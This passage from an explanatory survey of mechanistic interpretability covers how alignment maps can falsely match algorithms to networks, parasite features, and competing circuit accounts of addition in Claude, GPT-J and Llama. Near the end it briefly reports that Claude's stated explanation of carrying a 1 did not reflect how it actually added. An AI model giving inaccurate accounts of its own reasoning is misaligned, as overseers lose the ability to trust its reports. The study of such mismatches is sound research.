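A network may also use several procedures at once. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* mentions research that found several parallel pathways in Llama-2 7B, a larger language model, all writing the answer while the model reasoned step by step. It also notes that some models run more than one algorithm for the same task, as some of the networks trained on clock arithmetic seemed to do. A test that left only one algorithm would give the wrong result for such a network.

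## Which ways of matching a system to an algorithm should count?

Anyone who claims that a system implements an algorithm has to match the system's states to the algorithm's. If every way of matching them counts, almost any system may implement almost any algorithm. Philosophers first raised this problem about rocks and walls, and it has since come up again for neural networks.

### Rocks and walls

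In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam held that a physical system carries out a computation if we can pair its states with the computation's states so that the paired states occur in the same order. In 1988 he argued that ordinary objects meet this condition for every machine with finitely many states. John Searle argued in 1992 that, by this standard, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules would match the program.

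A two-state machine can track whether it has received an odd number of 1s. If it receives a 1 every second, it goes from "even" to "odd", back to "even", and then to "odd" again. A rock warming in the sun might be at 20.0, 20.1, 20.2 and 20.3 degrees at those four moments. If we let 20.0 and 20.2 stand for "even" and the other two temperatures for "odd", the rock goes through the right states in the right order. We could do the same for any other program, because we choose what each temperature stands for after we know both what the program does and what the rock does.

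David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a system must also behave correctly in circumstances that didn't arise. If the second input had been 0, the machine would have stayed in the same state, but the rock would have kept warming. Chalmers also required the state of a computation to have several components, each corresponding to its own part of the system, and the parts to affect one another as the components do. A rock's temperature has no such parts, whereas a system running the summing loop would have one part for the total and another for the counter, and resetting the total wouldn't change the counter.

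Geiger and colleagues point out that Putnam's and Searle's arguments concerned computations whose states have no separate parts, and that many people presumed causal requirements like Chalmers's would block these arguments. But these requirements don't settle how we may divide a system into parts. Researchers studying a trained network first use an alignment map to re-describe its internal state, then look for the parts in that description. With a sufficiently complicated map, they can find parts that have little to do with how the network works.

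### A match for every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that does the task. The match holds under every interchange intervention, including swaps of several variables at once. The theorem makes five assumptions:

1. We can put the possible inputs in a numbered list, as we can with texts or digital images.
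2. No two inputs produce the same state in any layer, so each layer contains enough information to identify the input.
3. For every layer and every possible answer, some setting of the layer's neurons makes the network give that answer.
4. The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network always gets the task right.

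Some networks don't meet the second assumption. In the hand-built network for comparing two pairs, the inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both set every neuron in the first hidden layer to 0. But Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights almost surely meet it, if we ignore rounding. They also found no two inputs with the same state in the small networks they tested. The third assumption can fail for language models with large vocabularies, though it rarely seems to in practice.

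The same task shows how the proof works. Suppose a trained network gives each of the 16 possible inputs a different state in some layer. We want to match it to the rival algorithm that compares A1 with A3 and A2 with A4, then checks whether the results agree. We can construct a map like this:

1. Number the inputs from 0 to 15 by reading them as binary numbers, so that (1, 1, 0, 1) is 13 and (1, 1, 1, 0) is 14.
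2. Re-describe the layer with three coordinates, one for each comparison and one spare. Set all three to the number of the input, so that the state for input 13 becomes (13, 13, 13).
3. To find the result of the first comparison, look up the input whose number is in the first coordinate. For input 13, A1 and A3 differ.
4. Swap the first coordinate of input 14 into the run on input 13, which gives (14, 13, 13). The network never produces this combination by itself, so we can choose which neuron values it stands for.
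5. Work out what the algorithm would do. A1 and A3 match in input 14, and A2 and A4 match in input 13, so the answer should be 1. Choose neuron values that make the network answer 1.

We then do the same for every other combination. We never run out of neuron values, because the combinations can be listed and real-valued neurons have too many possible settings to list. The full proof works through the network one layer at a time and uses the spare neuron to carry information forward.

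Constructing this map requires running the rival algorithm in step 5. The network supplies only a distinct label for each input and a way to produce each answer, and everything else comes from the map. This resembles the rock example, where we also chose the translation after working out what the program would do. But this match survives interventions on separate variables, so Geiger and colleagues consider the theorem an even stronger triviality argument than the older ones.

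The theorem applies only to algorithms that give the same answers as the network, so behaviour can still rule out the others. It also shows only that a suitable map exists, and doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues compare the map to extreme overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples.

### Matching algorithms to untrained networks

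Sutter and colleagues tested flexible maps in practice by using an invertible neural network as the alignment map and comparing it with the kind of linear map that distributed alignment search normally uses. They first trained small networks to more than 99% accuracy on the task with two pairs, where each object was a list of four numbers.

With linear maps, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of the algorithm with two comparisons fell substantially in the third layer. Researchers would normally take this as a sign that the comparisons are harder to find there. With the flexible map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The flexible map also reached an IIA of over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

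The search sometimes failed. An algorithm that stores the first object and leaves all comparisons to the end had an IIA of about 50% with every kind of map. Further tests suggested that the information was present but the map was too small to use it.

In the second experiment, language models with 31 million to 410 million weights had to complete sentences about two people, like the one about Mary and John. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second, and it outputs the other name. Only the two largest models learned the task, yet the flexible map reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because it assumes that the network can do the task.

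Linear maps gave more sensible results than the most flexible map, which scored close to 100% throughout training. The largest model began to learn the task about 3,000 steps into training, and the IIA of linear maps rose roughly as the model improved, coming close to 100% only when training was complete. This suggests that linear maps are preferable, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that preference formally. They also note that the IIA of linear maps was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even linear maps may have learned some of the task themselves.

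Some networks don't store all their variables linearly, so allowing only linear maps isn't a complete solution. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Róbert Csordás and colleagues of small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks stored a symbol's identity as a direction and its position in the sequence as a magnitude, so the same symbol in two positions lay on the same line. A researcher who allowed only linear maps could miss the algorithm in these networks, but allowing any map could let them find whatever they were looking for. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and recommend deciding case by case, based on how the network probably stores the variable.

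They also found that a flexible map failed on names that weren't in its own training data. It had apparently learned how to handle particular names, not how the model distinguishes a giver from a receiver.

### False matches with linear maps

Linear maps can also produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that uses singular and plural verbs correctly. The neuron is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. It has no outgoing connections, so it doesn't affect the model's behavior.

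Suppose the model also has a direction in its internal state that controls the verb, with values below 0 producing "is" and values above 0 producing "are". We choose a coordinate that runs diagonally between the added neuron and this direction, and swap its value from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man. With some invented numbers, the result is:

| | Added neuron | Verb direction | Verb |
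| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| "The woman next to the counter" | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| First sentence after the swap | 0 | 0.5 | are |

The two sentences differ by 2 on the added neuron, and the swap spreads this difference equally over both directions. The verb then changes as if the model had a rule that women take plural verbs, although it has no such rule and no part of it uses the added neuron.

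Sutter and colleagues use the term "parasite feature" for two directions that an alignment map joins although they are causally unrelated in the model. One direction separates the inputs and the other steers the output. The separating direction may still be useful to the model. For example, it may contain information about gender that the model uses for pronouns.

A little algebra shows why some linear maps are more prone to this than others. When we swap one coordinate of a linear map, the network's new state is:

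new state = base + [r · (source − base)] w

Here r is the direction the map reads and w is the direction it writes. The expression in square brackets measures how far the source and the base differ along r. In a rotation, r and w are the same direction, but in other invertible linear maps they can differ, so a map can read gender and write mostly verb number, amplifying the difference as much as necessary. Sutter and colleagues proved that such a map exists if a model has a separating direction and a steering direction, and the two classes of input are far enough apart compared with the variation within each. A rotation can't amplify the difference, so it can do the same only under stricter conditions.

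They then looked for parasite features in real models. They used maps that rotate the internal state and then apply a further linear change to just two coordinates, which makes them only slightly more flexible than rotations. One test used the absurd rule about women and plural verbs, and measured how much the maps raised the odds of the verb form the rule called for. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best rotation multiplied those odds by about 8, and the best of the more flexible maps by about 17. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map multiplied the odds by about 12, so the extra flexibility wasn't necessary.

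This example isn't very worrying, because the rule fails even without an intervention. In normal use, the models prefer singular verbs for all of these subjects, so no researcher would propose the rule.

The second test used a rule that researchers had proposed, schoolbook addition, in which 27 + 64 requires carrying a 1 and 18 + 11 doesn't. If a model stores whether to carry as a separate variable, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. Earlier researchers couldn't find the carry variable in it using rotations, but a search with the more flexible maps seemed to succeed.

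Sutter and colleagues checked this result by training maps so that the same swap would change the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10, which no method of addition would do. Every map succeeded on at least 96.6% of the tests. The original success is very weak evidence that the model carries a 1, since this way of training maps would have worked just as well for a carry worth 7.

Two other checks supported the same conclusion. First, the coordinates that separated sums with and without carrying were at right angles to those that changed the answer. By contrast, for a variable the model does use, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, inputs already lay in the region that produced their own verb form. Second, when the researchers deleted the two coordinates that the map had found, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of about 99.1% when they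 deleted random pairs. This second check is weaker because language models can partly compensate for missing parts. None of the checks rules out that the model carries a 1 and stores that fact non-linearly.

In a third example, the model judged the sentiment of sentences like "The concert was impressive and rewarding". The researchers trained a map to link entertainment with positive sentiment and food with negative. Swapping food for entertainment, or the reverse, raised the odds of the sentiment predicted by this false rule about 37-fold on average, even though none of the test words had been used to train the map. A swap that works on new inputs can therefore still be spurious.

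These checks are useful, especially trying the method on an obviously false rule, but they aren't a general test. Sutter and colleagues don't fully define "causally unrelated". They give only two signs of it: the features are unrelated in the training data, or moving along one direction doesn't affect how the model uses the other. To apply the second sign, a researcher must already know something about how the model's parts interact.

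### The earlier dispute about illusions

Researchers had already debated a special case of this problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described an "interpretability illusion" that arises from combining two directions: a disconnected one, which separates the inputs but has no effect on later layers, and a dormant one, which could change the output but has the same value for both inputs. Swapping values along the diagonal between them activates the dormant direction, and the output changes as if the network had already been using it.

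Makelov and colleagues studied distributed alignment search in a language model completing sentences about two people. The search identified a direction in one layer that seemed to store the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. It also found a direction elsewhere that did store the positions, which they confirmed with further experiments. They concluded that the method can work but that a successful swap must be supported by additional evidence.

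They also considered that the layer might really contain the variable twice, in two directions whose effects normally cancel out. They thought this unlikely because their results implied that nearly every such layer between two communicating parts would contain a similar pair.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024. In Sutter and colleagues' summary, the reply is that a network may store a genuine variable partly along directions that later layers ignore, so a swap that uses those directions isn't necessarily misleading. This is correct. If one input has the value −1 on both an ignored direction and an effective one, and another input has the value 1 on both, then the variable lies along the diagonal, and it is right to swap the whole diagonal.

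The two cases differ in whether the effective direction changes with the variable in normal runs. It does in this example, but in an illusion the direction is dormant. In a parasite feature, the direction may change for other reasons, such as a plural subject, but not with the variable the map is supposed to identify. Researchers can check this by measuring the effective direction without intervening.

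### A circuit with an idle part

Geiger and colleagues accept that the loose definition of implementation allows strange cases, which they illustrate with two circuits for the two-pair task. The first, M, is the familiar algorithm, in which B1 compares the first pair, B2 compares the second, and C compares the results. In the second, M*, D1 compares the first pair, but D2 calculates the final answer directly from all four inputs. C copies D2, so D1 has no effect on the answer.

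We can still translate M* into M. B1 is D1, and B2 is 1 if D1 and D2 are equal and 0 otherwise. This works because the final answer agrees with the first comparison exactly when the second pair matches. In the table, the base is (1, 1, 0, 1) and the source is (1, 0, 1, 1).

| | Base | Source | Base with B1 from the source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B1, B2 in M | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| D1, D2 in M* | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
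| Answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If we changed only D1 in M*, the answer would stay at 0. But to keep B2 the same, the translation also has to change D2, which holds the answer. Geiger and colleagues describe the equivalent operation on the circuit's rules, which is closer to rebuilding the circuit than to adjusting one of its parts. To set B1 to 0, we fix D1 at 0 and replace D2's rule with one that gives 1 when A3 and A4 differ.

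A ban on non-linear maps would exclude this translation. If we draw the four possible pairs of values of D1 and D2 as the corners of a square, the translation exchanges two neighbouring corners and leaves the other two in place, which no linear map can do. But the ban would also exclude networks that really store symbols non-linearly.

Geiger and colleagues consider other restrictions, such as requiring the parts to be "natural" in some deeper sense or to represent something according to an independent theory of representation. On their view, a causal explanation of a system says what would happen if things were different and how to control the system, and they reply that such an explanation doesn't need these restrictions. An unrestricted match already provides it, at least in principle, for every question the algorithm raises. They therefore keep the loose definition and accept that M*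 implements M.

They also require a good explanation to predict behaviour on new inputs. If we cared only about one fixed list of inputs and outputs for one system at one time, they think a match would be almost all we could ask for. But we have usually seen only a small sample of what a system does. We may also want to know how it will behave after further training, and the task may be open-ended.

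According to Geiger and colleagues, whether an algorithm predicts well depends on how the system implements it. The child in their example will succeed with arrows only if the arrows feed into the same comparison as the faces did. This is likely if the variables in our translation are ones the system uses, and unlikely if we assembled them from unrelated parts. Researchers therefore have to know something about how the system works and learns. The suitable maps may differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

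This seems right for maps that only memorise, like the one that failed on new names. It is less clear that new inputs can separate M from M*. If arrows reach both circuits as 0s and 1s in A3 and A4, both give the right answer.

Further learning is a better test. Suppose we teach a system that a smile and a laugh now count as the same expression, but show it only examples in which the first pair matches. A system built like M can change the rule for B2 once, and the change will carry over to cases where the first pair differs. If a system built like M* stores D2's rule as a table of all 16 inputs, it will change only the rows it has practised and keep giving its old answers for the others. M and M* then predict different answers after the lesson, even though their answers were identical before it.

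The requirement to predict can also favour an algorithm that fits less well. Suppose a network follows M except that it treats one pair of different faces as the same. An algorithm with that mistake built in would match the network perfectly. Geiger and colleagues argue that M may still be the better explanation, because it is simpler and lets us say that the network has misrepresented the two faces. If the network tends to correct such mistakes, M will also better predict what it does later. A perfect IIA is therefore neither sufficient nor always necessary for a good explanation.

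### Do internal variables predict mistakes?

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether knowing a model's internal variables helps to predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. One task asks whether an item's price lies between two limits. The proposed algorithm checks the price against each limit and answers "yes" if the price passes both checks. The researchers located the variables using ordinary questions in dollars, then changed details that shouldn't matter, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. This made the model less accurate, and the researchers tried to predict which answers would be wrong.

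Their best method, counterfactual simulation, works like this:

1. Use distributed alignment search on ordinary questions to find the coordinates that store the algorithm's variables.
2. Give the model an unfamiliar question, and record its answer and the values of those coordinates.
3. Copy the values into runs on several ordinary questions that the model answers correctly.
4. Measure how strongly the model now favours the answer it gave to the unfamiliar question. The more strongly it does, the more likely that answer is to be correct.

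A model using its normal procedure should get its answer from these variables, whatever else the question contains. So if copying them doesn't reproduce the answer, the model probably reached it another way.

Huang and colleagues tried this on five tasks, including the sentences about two people, factual questions and multiple-choice exam questions. They scored each method by AUC-ROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. On ordinary questions, methods based on the causal variables did about as well as the model's own confidence, or slightly better. On unfamiliar questions, these methods did significantly better than those that used confidence or internal activity chosen without a causal analysis. Counterfactual simulation improved the average score by 13.84% over the earlier methods.

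This is good evidence that some matches reflect how a model works, because a map that had only memorised the ordinary questions probably wouldn't help with the unfamiliar ones. It also supports using linear maps for these tasks, since the researchers tried no other kind. But for some tasks, researchers had identified only part of the mechanism, so good predictions don't require knowing the whole algorithm.

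The study doesn't show that only one algorithm fits each system. For each task, Huang and colleagues took an algorithm that earlier researchers had proposed and compared its variables with features that weren't based on causal analysis. They didn't compare the algorithm with others that pass the same tests, such as those Méloux and colleagues found in tiny networks. Two algorithms that use the same coordinates could predict the same mistakes equally well.

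This matters most when the steps differ, as they do in M and M*. A researcher would then have to find inputs, damage or further training for which the candidates predict different results, and test which prediction is right.

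## How well do current methods identify algorithms in real networks?

In their survey *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) define mechanistic interpretability as the attempt to translate the inner workings of neural networks into algorithms that people can understand. They find that most research attempts only part of this, such as locating one feature or one circuit. Addition in language models is one of the few cases where several teams have tried to describe a whole procedure. Their descriptions sound very different, even when they studied the same models.

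### Two paths in Claude

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the details behind Anthropic's finding that Claude adds 36 and 59 along two paths. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024. They built a replacement model, in which 30 million simpler units, called features, approximately reproduce the activity of Claude's neurons. They then traced which features led to an answer and tested the main links by changing those features in Claude itself.

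On the first path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the second path, a feature for "6 plus 9" leads to one for sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This method works without carrying a 1 as long as the estimate is off by less than 5.

Lindsey and colleagues compare the "6 plus 9" feature to an entry in a lookup table, as if Claude had memorised the sums of single digits. The feature was also active in text with no explicit sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Claude had to supply the year. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with "9 plus 9", Claude's answer changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature is a reusable step in addition and not part of a memorised answer to one problem.

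The account has large gaps. The replacement model reproduces Claude imperfectly, and it uses Claude's attention patterns without explaining how they are computed. The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. The team traced only a few sums in full, so there is no estimate of how much of Claude's addition the two paths explain.

### Numbers on a helix

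In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. They concluded that all three use a version of the clock algorithm, which small networks can learn for modular addition.

On this account, a model places each number on four circles, which start over after 2, 5, 10 and 100. It also stores the number's size along a straight line. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole arrangement a helix. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles on every circle. For 36 + 59, the angles in fractions of a turn are:

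| Circle starts over after | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | What it implies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0, after a full turn | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10, after a full turn | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | Its last two digits are 95 |

The line distinguishes 95 from 195. As in the clock networks, using several circles makes the answer easier to distinguish from nearby numbers, since 94 and 95 are only 3.6° apart on the largest circle but on opposite sides of the smallest.

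To test the helix, the researchers ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number. They replaced its internal state for that number with the state that a fitted helix predicted for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21. Copying the real state for the right number raised it by 8.34, so the helix reproduced about 86% of the effect. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

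They also traced the order of the steps in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the end of the prompt. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. GPT-J still solved 80% of the problems when about 1% of its neurons worked normally and the rest were fixed at their average values. When the researchers replaced the inputs to those working neurons with formulas based on the helix, the model kept about 75% of that performance.

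Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the middle step, in which they suspect the neurons use trigonometric identities to build the helix for the sum. Clock and pizza networks can store numbers on the same circles but combine them differently. The experiments therefore support the helix much more strongly than they support the clock algorithm. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama than in the other two models. In other tasks, such as dividing by 5, the helix did worse than the same number of directions chosen by a standard statistical method, so the models may store something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

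### A bag of heuristics

A few months earlier, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They argued that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each make some answers more likely, rather than with a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

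In the smaller Llama model, one neuron is active in subtraction problems when the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to even numbers, certain digits or certain remainders. For 226 − 68, many neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, but no single neuron picks it out.

The researchers found these neurons by copying activity from one problem into another and seeing which changes affected the answer. They selected 200 neurons in each of the model's 16 later layers, about 1.5% of the neurons in those layers. Then they compared the problems that most activated each neuron with the problems that fitted each rule on a list. If the two sets overlapped by more than 60%, they assigned the rule to the neuron. This gave a rule to 91% of the 3,200 neurons selected for each operation.

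Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems that fitted the rule. Accuracy fell less on other problems, so the rules describe what the neurons contribute. Accuracy on the problems that fitted the rule didn't fall to zero, partly because each problem fits several rules.

The larger circuit that contains these neurons had a faithfulness of 0.96, where 1 means it does as well as the whole model. This measure is generous because it divides the right answer's score by the highest score. If the right answer scores 19 and a wrong one scores 20, the circuit gets the problem wrong but has a ratio of 0.95 before the baseline adjustment.

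The rules explain the model's mistakes less well. Nikankin and colleagues expected the model to fail when too few rules applied, but in a sample of 100 problems, more rules applied on average to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right. The neurons' combined contribution to the right answer was slightly weaker when the model failed. The researchers also acknowledge that people wrote the list of rules, so it may not match the abstractions the model learned.

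### Do the accounts conflict?

Both Kantamneni and Tegmark and Nikankin and colleagues studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models can't explain why only one team found an algorithm. Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the same kinds of activity:

| What the activity tracks | Lindsey and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark | Nikankin and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
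| Last digit of the sum | A feature for sums ending in 5 | The circle that starts over after 10 | A rule about remainders |
| Rough size of the sum | A feature for sums near 92 | The line and the circle that starts over after 100 | A rule about ranges |
| Last digit of one number | A feature for numbers ending in 9 | That number's own helix | A rule about one of the two numbers |

A neuron that is active for sums ending in 5 follows a simple rule. It also follows a wave with a period of 10, because it is active at every tenth number. Nikankin and colleagues regard such waves as only part of the mechanism, because many neurons respond to other patterns.

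The accounts disagree about how the parts are organised. The rules in a bag of heuristics are unordered and each affect the answer independently, while the clock algorithm has ordered steps whose parts fit together. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found considerable organisation in Llama 3.1 8B. They identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer, that contribute most directly to the model's internal representation of the sum. These neurons form separate clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. We can picture each neuron as contributing an arrow on its cluster's circle, and the arrows in a cluster add up to one that points to the answer.

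Setting the 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in that layer to zero reduced accuracy only to 86%. Neurons that seem to follow unrelated rules when examined one at a time can therefore be parts of a few circles. This is strong evidence for the circles in one layer, but the neurons Nikankin and colleagues studied were spread over 16 layers, and some of those may be less organised.

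The same 28 neurons also help Llama compute which month comes six months after August. Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It doesn't add modulo 12, even though it stores the months in a circle. When Feucht and colleagues copied the internal sum from such questions into an ordinary addition problem, the model output the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle.

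This experiment also showed where some of Llama's errors arise. Llama often fails on questions that add a large number of months, such as which month is twenty months after October. In 63% of the tests on wrongly answered questions, copying the internal sum still produced the right number, which is 30 in the October example. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month, a step that Feucht and colleagues didn't analyse.

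They also made progress on how the two numbers combine. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of the model's internal state. For questions about months, days or hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one reading that depends on the starting point and another that depends on the amount added. For example, one neuron responds to starting times that are multiples of 5 and to added amounts that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5.

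The product is large only for certain pairs, like an entry in Claude's lookup table. But the clock's identities also multiply a wave from one number by a wave from the other, and the two descriptions are hard to tell apart with only five positions on a circle. In ordinary addition, the combining step is less clear because both readings depend on both numbers.

A model with a lookup table that stored a separate entry for every pair of digits would use a different algorithm from a model that performed a rotation with a few smooth waves. Nobody has yet shown which better describes Claude. The evidence from Llama suggests that the accounts match on most of the parts but leave this step unsettled.

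Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found parts similar to Claude's in Llama 3.1 8B by a different method. They looked for Claude's features directly in the model's neurons, which avoids the errors of a replacement model. For each possible last digit, they found at least one neuron whose contribution to the answer closely tracked sums ending in that digit. They also looked for neurons that tracked remainders after division by numbers other than 10, and found close matches only for 2 and 5, which divide 10. The neurons for the tens digit were noisier, and may track the sum's rough size instead.

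These neurons also show the limits of automatic labelling. Most of their computer-generated descriptions didn't mention their role in adding numbers. One neuron tracked sums ending in 7, but its description was about the format of years in texts on American presidents.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* that three Llama 3 models each use a compact set of shared neurons for arithmetic problems written in symbols, words and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed it in another, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. This result is weaker evidence of a shared procedure than it seems, because the activity came from layers where the answer was already readable, and the copying may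 have transferred a finished answer.

### Does the model carry the 1?

Claude's explanation that it had carried the 1 did not help identify these parts. Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer in the conversation where Claude gave that explanation and found the same two paths as before. They suggest that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add by a separate process. This kind of training does not require the model's explanation to match how it adds.

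The tracing was incomplete, so it could have missed a carry, but evidence from Llama supports the same conclusion. Aaron Mueller and colleagues published the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark in 2025 to compare research methods. It included an algorithm for two-digit addition with a variable for the carry. Sutter and colleagues found that the apparent match for this variable was spurious.

Transformers can learn to carry when their training favours it. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer that learned multiplication from suitably formatted problems and developed an explicit representation of the carry. According to the paper, this does not contradict the results on large language models, because their training data never required them to carry systematically.

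The errors larger models make in addition rule out many procedures but don't show that the models carry as in the schoolbook method. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's wrong answers and 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's are consistent with one of two slips in that method. Either the digits of a number are misaligned, or the model carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. But a model that only estimated the size of a column's sum would also confuse 9 with 10.

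### Scores for finding circuits

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark also tests methods for locating circuits. A method ranks a model's parts, or the connections between them, by importance. Testers build circuits of increasing size from the top of the ranking and give everything outside the circuit the activity it had on a different prompt. Faithfulness is 1 if the circuit then behaves like the full model. The overall score is:

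score = ∫ |1 − faithfulness(Cₖ)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

Here Cₖ is the circuit that contains a fraction k of the model's connections. The score is the average distance from perfect faithfulness over all circuit sizes, so a lower score is better.

Arora and colleagues compared their method, RelP, with the benchmark's published results on Llama 3.1. The table shows some of the results. EAP and NAP are existing methods that estimate the importance of connections (EAP) and parts (NAP) from how sensitive the output is to small changes in them.

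| Task | Random ranking | NAP | EAP | RelP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences about two people | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Science questions (easier) | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Science questions (harder) | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The best methods get nearly perfect benchmark scores on arithmetic, even though researchers still disagree about the algorithm. They can do so because the benchmark checks whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, without requiring anyone to explain what the circuit computes. Each part of a circuit is also very large, either an attention head or a whole layer of neurons, and one such layer in Llama 3.1 8B has about 14,000 neurons.

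Circuits made of individual neurons are closer to the steps of an algorithm. Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that Llama uses to match verbs to singular and plural subjects. They measured faithfulness and also completeness, which tests whether the model loses this ability when they disable the circuit by setting its neurons to their average values. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both.

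Requiring a circuit to be complete helps with the problem of multiple circuits. If a second, independent circuit could do the task in the intact model, disabling the first would leave the ability in place, so the first would not be complete. But a complete circuit can still have more than one interpretation.

The size of a circuit also depends on what researchers count as a part. Arora and colleagues found circuits about 100 times smaller when they used the neurons' own activations as parts than when they used the individual values in the layers' outputs, which mix many neurons together. A large circuit may therefore reflect the choice of parts more than the complexity of the algorithm.

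### Networks with a known algorithm

With an ordinary language model, testers have no correct algorithm to compare an explanation with. They can solve this by building a network that runs a known algorithm. RASP is a small programming language designed for this kind of work, with operations that resemble a transformer's. Some operations gather information from selected positions in a text, and others transform the information at each position. Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer that runs it.

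Compiled networks are easier to study than trained ones because, as Sun and Toneva note, they contain only the components their program needs. A newer technique translates them into networks whose weights are distributed like those of ordinary trained transformers. InterpBench, a 2024 collection of test networks, also relies on training networks to follow known programs. Sun and Toneva mention existing collections of 121 and 86 RASP programs, so researchers can test a method on many algorithms.

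If a method can't find the algorithm in a compiled network, we have good reason to distrust it on a language model, where the task is harder. Success is weaker evidence, because compiled networks lack many of the features that make other networks hard to interpret, such as backups, counterweights and information spread over many neurons. Testers also know that a compiled network implements a short program, which a trained network may not.

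Networks trained to follow a program are more realistic. The training ensures that the chosen algorithm matches the network, but other algorithms may match it too. Méloux and colleagues found several matching algorithms in networks of just a few neurons. A method that reports a different algorithm from the chosen one may therefore still be correct, and a method that reports the chosen one may have missed others. These networks are more useful for measuring how often a method includes parts that do nothing or overlooks parts that matter.

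Researchers traced the procedure that OpenAI's sparse models use to match quotation marks. The models learned this procedure in training, so the result is better evidence that current methods can identify learned procedures than success with a compiled program. However, forcing most of the weights to zero may change what a model learns, so an ordinary model might match quotation marks in another way.

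### Turning a transformer back into a program

Several teams have tried to reverse Tracr by recovering RASP programs from compiled networks. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) went further and recovered programs from small transformers they trained in the normal way. The tasks included sorting numbers, copying text and checking whether brackets match.

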